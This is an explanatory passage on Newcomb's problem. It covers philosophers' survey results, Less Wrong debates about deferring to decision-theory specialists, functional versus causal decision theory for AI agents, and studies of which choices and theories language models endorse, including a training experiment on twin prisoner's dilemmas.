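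Asking a model directly what percentage of philosophers take both boxes would match the Metasurvey more closely. Models may well do better at this, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that they describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate its members. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Newcomb's problem. It would also face the problem that deterred Bourget and Chalmers from running a second Metasurvey, because the results have been online since 2009 and a model could have learned them in training.

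## The survey figures in arguments about how AI agents should decide

Some of the people who read the Newcomb figures most closely wanted to know how an AI system should make decisions. Many of them wrote for Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long argued for one-boxing. In a 2013 post there, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, wondered whether the figures should change his mind about taking one box. Most philosophers with a view disagreed with him, and specialists in decision theory were the most likely to disagree.

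### Specialists, students and Less Wrong readers

Shulman compared the 2009 answers with those from a 2012 survey of the forum's readers. The last column below excludes respondents who didn't pick a side.

| Group | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxing, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| All target faculty, 2009 | 292 | 198 | 60% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 35 | 40 | 47% |
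| Less Wrong readers, 2012 | 78 | 726 | 10% |

The undergraduates were undecided. Two-thirds of them gave an "other" answer, compared with one specialist in eight, and a lead of five votes could easily be chance. The nine-to-one majority among Less Wrong readers needs more explaining, especially since two-boxers tended to share the forum's views on other subjects, such as atheism and the physical nature of the mind. The specialists were more atheist and more physicalist than other faculty, so a Less Wrong reader couldn't easily dismiss them as generally muddled.

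Shulman considered whether the readers were hedging between the two theories. Suppose someone gives credence c to the evidential calculation, on which one-boxing is worth $979,000 more, and the rest to the causal one, on which two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. One-boxing is the better choice if c × $979,000 is greater than (1 − c) × $1,000, that is, if c is above about 0.1%. This treats a dollar under one theory as equal to a dollar under the other, which a convinced two-boxer could reject. But when Shulman polled readers on their confidence in one-boxing, most put it at 99% or more. He called the poll a weak test, and it was, because a person who hedges can be very sure that hedging favours one box.

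Another possible explanation was the readers' familiarity with computer science. Computer scientists had studied games between programs that can read each other's code, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. If a programmer rewrote one of two copies to defect, the other would stop cooperating. Shulman guessed that graduate students who read this work, and thought about which algorithm they would write, would move towards one-boxing. He doubted that this could turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into a majority of nine to one for one-boxing.

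He also suspected that the forum's readers had been swayed by hearing mostly one side, since nearly every post about decision theory there had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. He thought opinion might shift if academics came and argued for two-boxing. Other polls make his suspicion more plausible. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered all the Newcomb polls they could find, and according to a summary on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, most groups outside philosophy were fairly evenly split, leaning towards one-boxing. The forum's readers were much further from an even split than the philosophers were.

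### Whether to defer to the specialists

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote about decision theorists again when new figures came out. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* (2021) he reported that 73% of the 48 who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. He thought them "astonishingly wrong". Of the 26 other fields he compared, only aesthetics (14 respondents) and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17) leaned towards one box.

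Bensinger tentatively suggested that people in such fields answer more like the public because they have had less contact with analytic philosophy. Philosophers of gender, race and sexuality didn't fit this explanation, since they favoured two boxes by 54% to 23%. He said this confused him, and that with only 13 respondents a single email thread in one department could have produced the result. A commenter pointed out that Bensinger attributed one-boxing in some fields to distance from decision theorists' arguments and in others to the good sense to see through them, and that together these explanations could account for almost any pattern.

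The evidence that most specialists favor two-boxing is stronger than the evidence for these comparisons. In 2009 specialists were about ten points more likely to favor two-boxing than the faculty as a whole, but only 27 of them took a side, so the standard error was nearly nine points. In 2020 about 78% of the specialists who took a side chose two boxes, some 22 points above the broader population, with a standard error of about six. Bensinger also thought specialists in leading departments had moved further towards two-boxing since 2009, but that comparison involves only about twenty people in the later survey, too few to support the conclusion.

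There is a case for deferring to the specialists. They know the arguments on both sides, and an ordinary misunderstanding can't explain their answer. Some people take both boxes because they hope to outwit the predictor, but a decision theorist knows the story gives her no special reason to expect to succeed. Two-boxing is also more common at each stage from undergraduate to specialist. And Bensinger himself admired the specialists' answers on other questions, including the nature of time and whether a person could survive as a computer emulation. One two-boxer in the comments thought this agreement should have made Bensinger ask whether the specialists were also right about Newcomb's problem.

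The rise with training has other possible causes. Philosophers invented much of CDT in response to Newcomb's problem, and people who find the theory confused have less reason to specialise in it. Those who do specialise then learn the problem from other specialists' writing. The surveys compared different people at different stages, so they can't show whether the rise comes from better judgment, selection or habits picked up in the field. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, makes fun of the experts in a short play, *Newcomb University*. Children, animals and first-year students keep their fingers out of some peculiar electrical outlets, while a professor of causal decision theory reasons that she should put hers in and gets shocked repeatedly. The joke works only for people who already accept the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

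In the comments on Bensinger's post, the main reply to the call for deference was that "argument screens off authority". A person who already understands why experts favour two boxes would count the same evidence twice if she also gave weight to their votes. This is right if she has judged the arguments as well as they have, but if she may have missed something, the disagreement of three specialists in four is a reason to look again. However, the arguments are short and public, and about one specialist in five has studied them and still takes one box. The worry about selection also applies to Less Wrong, probably more strongly, since its readers chose a forum whose best-known writer championed one-boxing.

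### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky had a more direct reason to set aside the specialists' majority view. He thought both standard theories were mistaken. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) begins from the idea that a decision is the output of a procedure that can run in more than one place. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine the procedure giving a different answer on only one of them. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator.

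FDT tells the agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her procedure everywhere that something runs or predicts it. Written out, the three theories differ in one place. Each picks the act a with the highest expected payoff, where V is the payoff and E its expected value:

- EDT uses E(V | act = a).
- CDT uses E(V | do(act = a)).
- FDT uses E(V | do(output of the agent's procedure = a)).

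The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable directly and updates only what depends on it. If the agent sets her act, the contents of the box stay the same, and taking two boxes is better by $1,000. If she sets the output of her decision procedure, the prediction changes too, because it depends on the same output. Her expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box.

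The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion, a case similar to Nozick's story of the gene for scholarship. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who follows the simplest form of EDT won't smoke. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion isn't a model of her reasoning and wouldn't change if her reasoning came out differently. So she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one, a combination that neither CDT nor simple EDT recommends.

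Yudkowsky and Soares think the matter is especially pressing for AI, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Programmers also base their behaviour on predictions of what a system will do. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they are CDT agents, each reasons that defecting can't affect the other copy, so both defect and get $1,000 each. FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

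To consider an act she won't choose, an FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and then work out what else would be different. Nobody has a general method for working that out, which is a serious gap in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The answer is clear enough for two copies of the same code, but much less clear for a predictor who relies on the agent's age and past habits, since such a forecast may not involve anything like her reasoning.

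The 2017 paper cites neither the Survey nor the Metasurvey. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people favour taking both boxes when the boxes are transparent, but they give no figures. Their case depends on how much agents earn, so a count of philosophers' views would have added little to it. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

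### Choosing an act and designing an agent

A two-boxer can accept much of this as advice to programmers. Suppose a developer writes a program tonight, the predictor reads its code tomorrow morning and fills the boxes, and the program chooses in the afternoon. The developer's choice of code affects the prediction, so under CDT, one-boxing code is worth $990,000 and two-boxing code is worth $11,000, and she should write the first. By the afternoon the contents of the boxes can't change, so if she could then choose freely herself, she should take both under CDT. These conclusions are consistent because the two choices come at different times and have different effects.

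Under CDT, a person should also take a pill that would make her a one-boxer, if she can take it before the prediction. Once the predictor has left, she would do better to take both boxes, if the pill still allowed it. The causal decision theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, that problems of this kind penalise rational behaviour, so the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they chose well. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds to this even when both boxes are transparent. He thinks it rational to take both because the agent can see what she would get, though he grants that nearly all of those who would irrationally take one end up with a million.

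Yudkowsky and Soares are unconvinced, arguing that if it is rational to commit in advance to taking one box, it is also rational to act as though one had done so, and that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational plans can be inconsistent over time. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reject such inconsistency and argue for one-boxing on the ground that a rational person's intentions must be consistent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone.

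One objection to demanding that a theory endorse itself is that if a rich eccentric paid a million dollars to everyone who abandoned FDT, FDT agents would have a good reason to abandon it too. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such cases prove nothing, but they think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what people do, not to how they decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and one of their examples shows the difficulty. In a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, the FDT agent always loses, even though the rules mention only acts.

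CDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing code when the predictor inspects the finished program, but they can still disagree when the predictor made its forecast earlier. CDT recommends one-boxing code only if the choice of code can still affect the prediction. If the predictor studied the developer last year and forecast what kind of program she would write, CDT therefore recommends code that takes both boxes. FDT recommends one-boxing code in that case, provided that the forecast came from a model of her reasoning.

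The Survey's only question about Newcomb's problem was "one box or two boxes?" A philosopher who would take both boxes herself but program a machine to take one had good reason to answer "two boxes". The 59.6% figure for two-boxing therefore doesn't measure support for two-boxing machines, and some of those respondents might have designed the same agent as the one-boxers. The forecasters' average prediction of 60.0% has the same limit, because they were predicting answers to that question.

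Nobody in this dispute appears to have used the Metasurvey's predictions. Shulman and Bensinger argue entirely from vote shares. Spencer also cites the Survey, but as a more rigorous check on Nozick's impression that people divide over the problem. The predictions wouldn't have helped much with the argument about deference, because forecasters estimated the views of the whole target faculty, not the specialists.

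### How language models answer

The main collection of test questions for language models is DTBench, which Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. It covers situations in which an agent faces copies of itself or accurate predictions of its behaviour. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its 537 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%. The other 130 questions ask what the model favours and have no answer key.

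Where models have stated a preference, it has mostly been the opposite of the specialists'. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that the leading models all took one box. An early 2026 follow-up, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found the same with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4. These models also chose to smoke in the lesion case, and FDT recommends both choices. Later in 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100.

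Models may not act on the preferences they state. The write-up of the 2025 test warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. It also reports signs from pilot runs that models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

The Kimi experiment showed that training can also change the preference. The researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 responses at a time and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperated, each cooperator averaged −0.07 points and each defector 1.07. Training then reinforced defection because it scored above the group's average, even though 16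 cooperators would have earned a point each and 16 defectors nothing.

After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers had designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be when commercial models are trained.

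One attitude question, similar to Shulman's, asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT, given that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among Less Wrong users. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% after it. In one response from before the training, Kimi treated the poll as modest evidence from a thoughtful group. In another, from after an earlier training run, it dismissed the forum's users as amateurs and said that philosophers more often take two boxes.

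A model can use philosophers' votes as evidence in its reasoning, subject to the same doubts about expertise and selection that apply when people use them. The votes are a poor guide to how developers should train a model, because a developer usually decides how a system will treat its copies, or people who can examine its code, before they predict what it will do. At that point, even a committed two-boxer may want the system to take one box.
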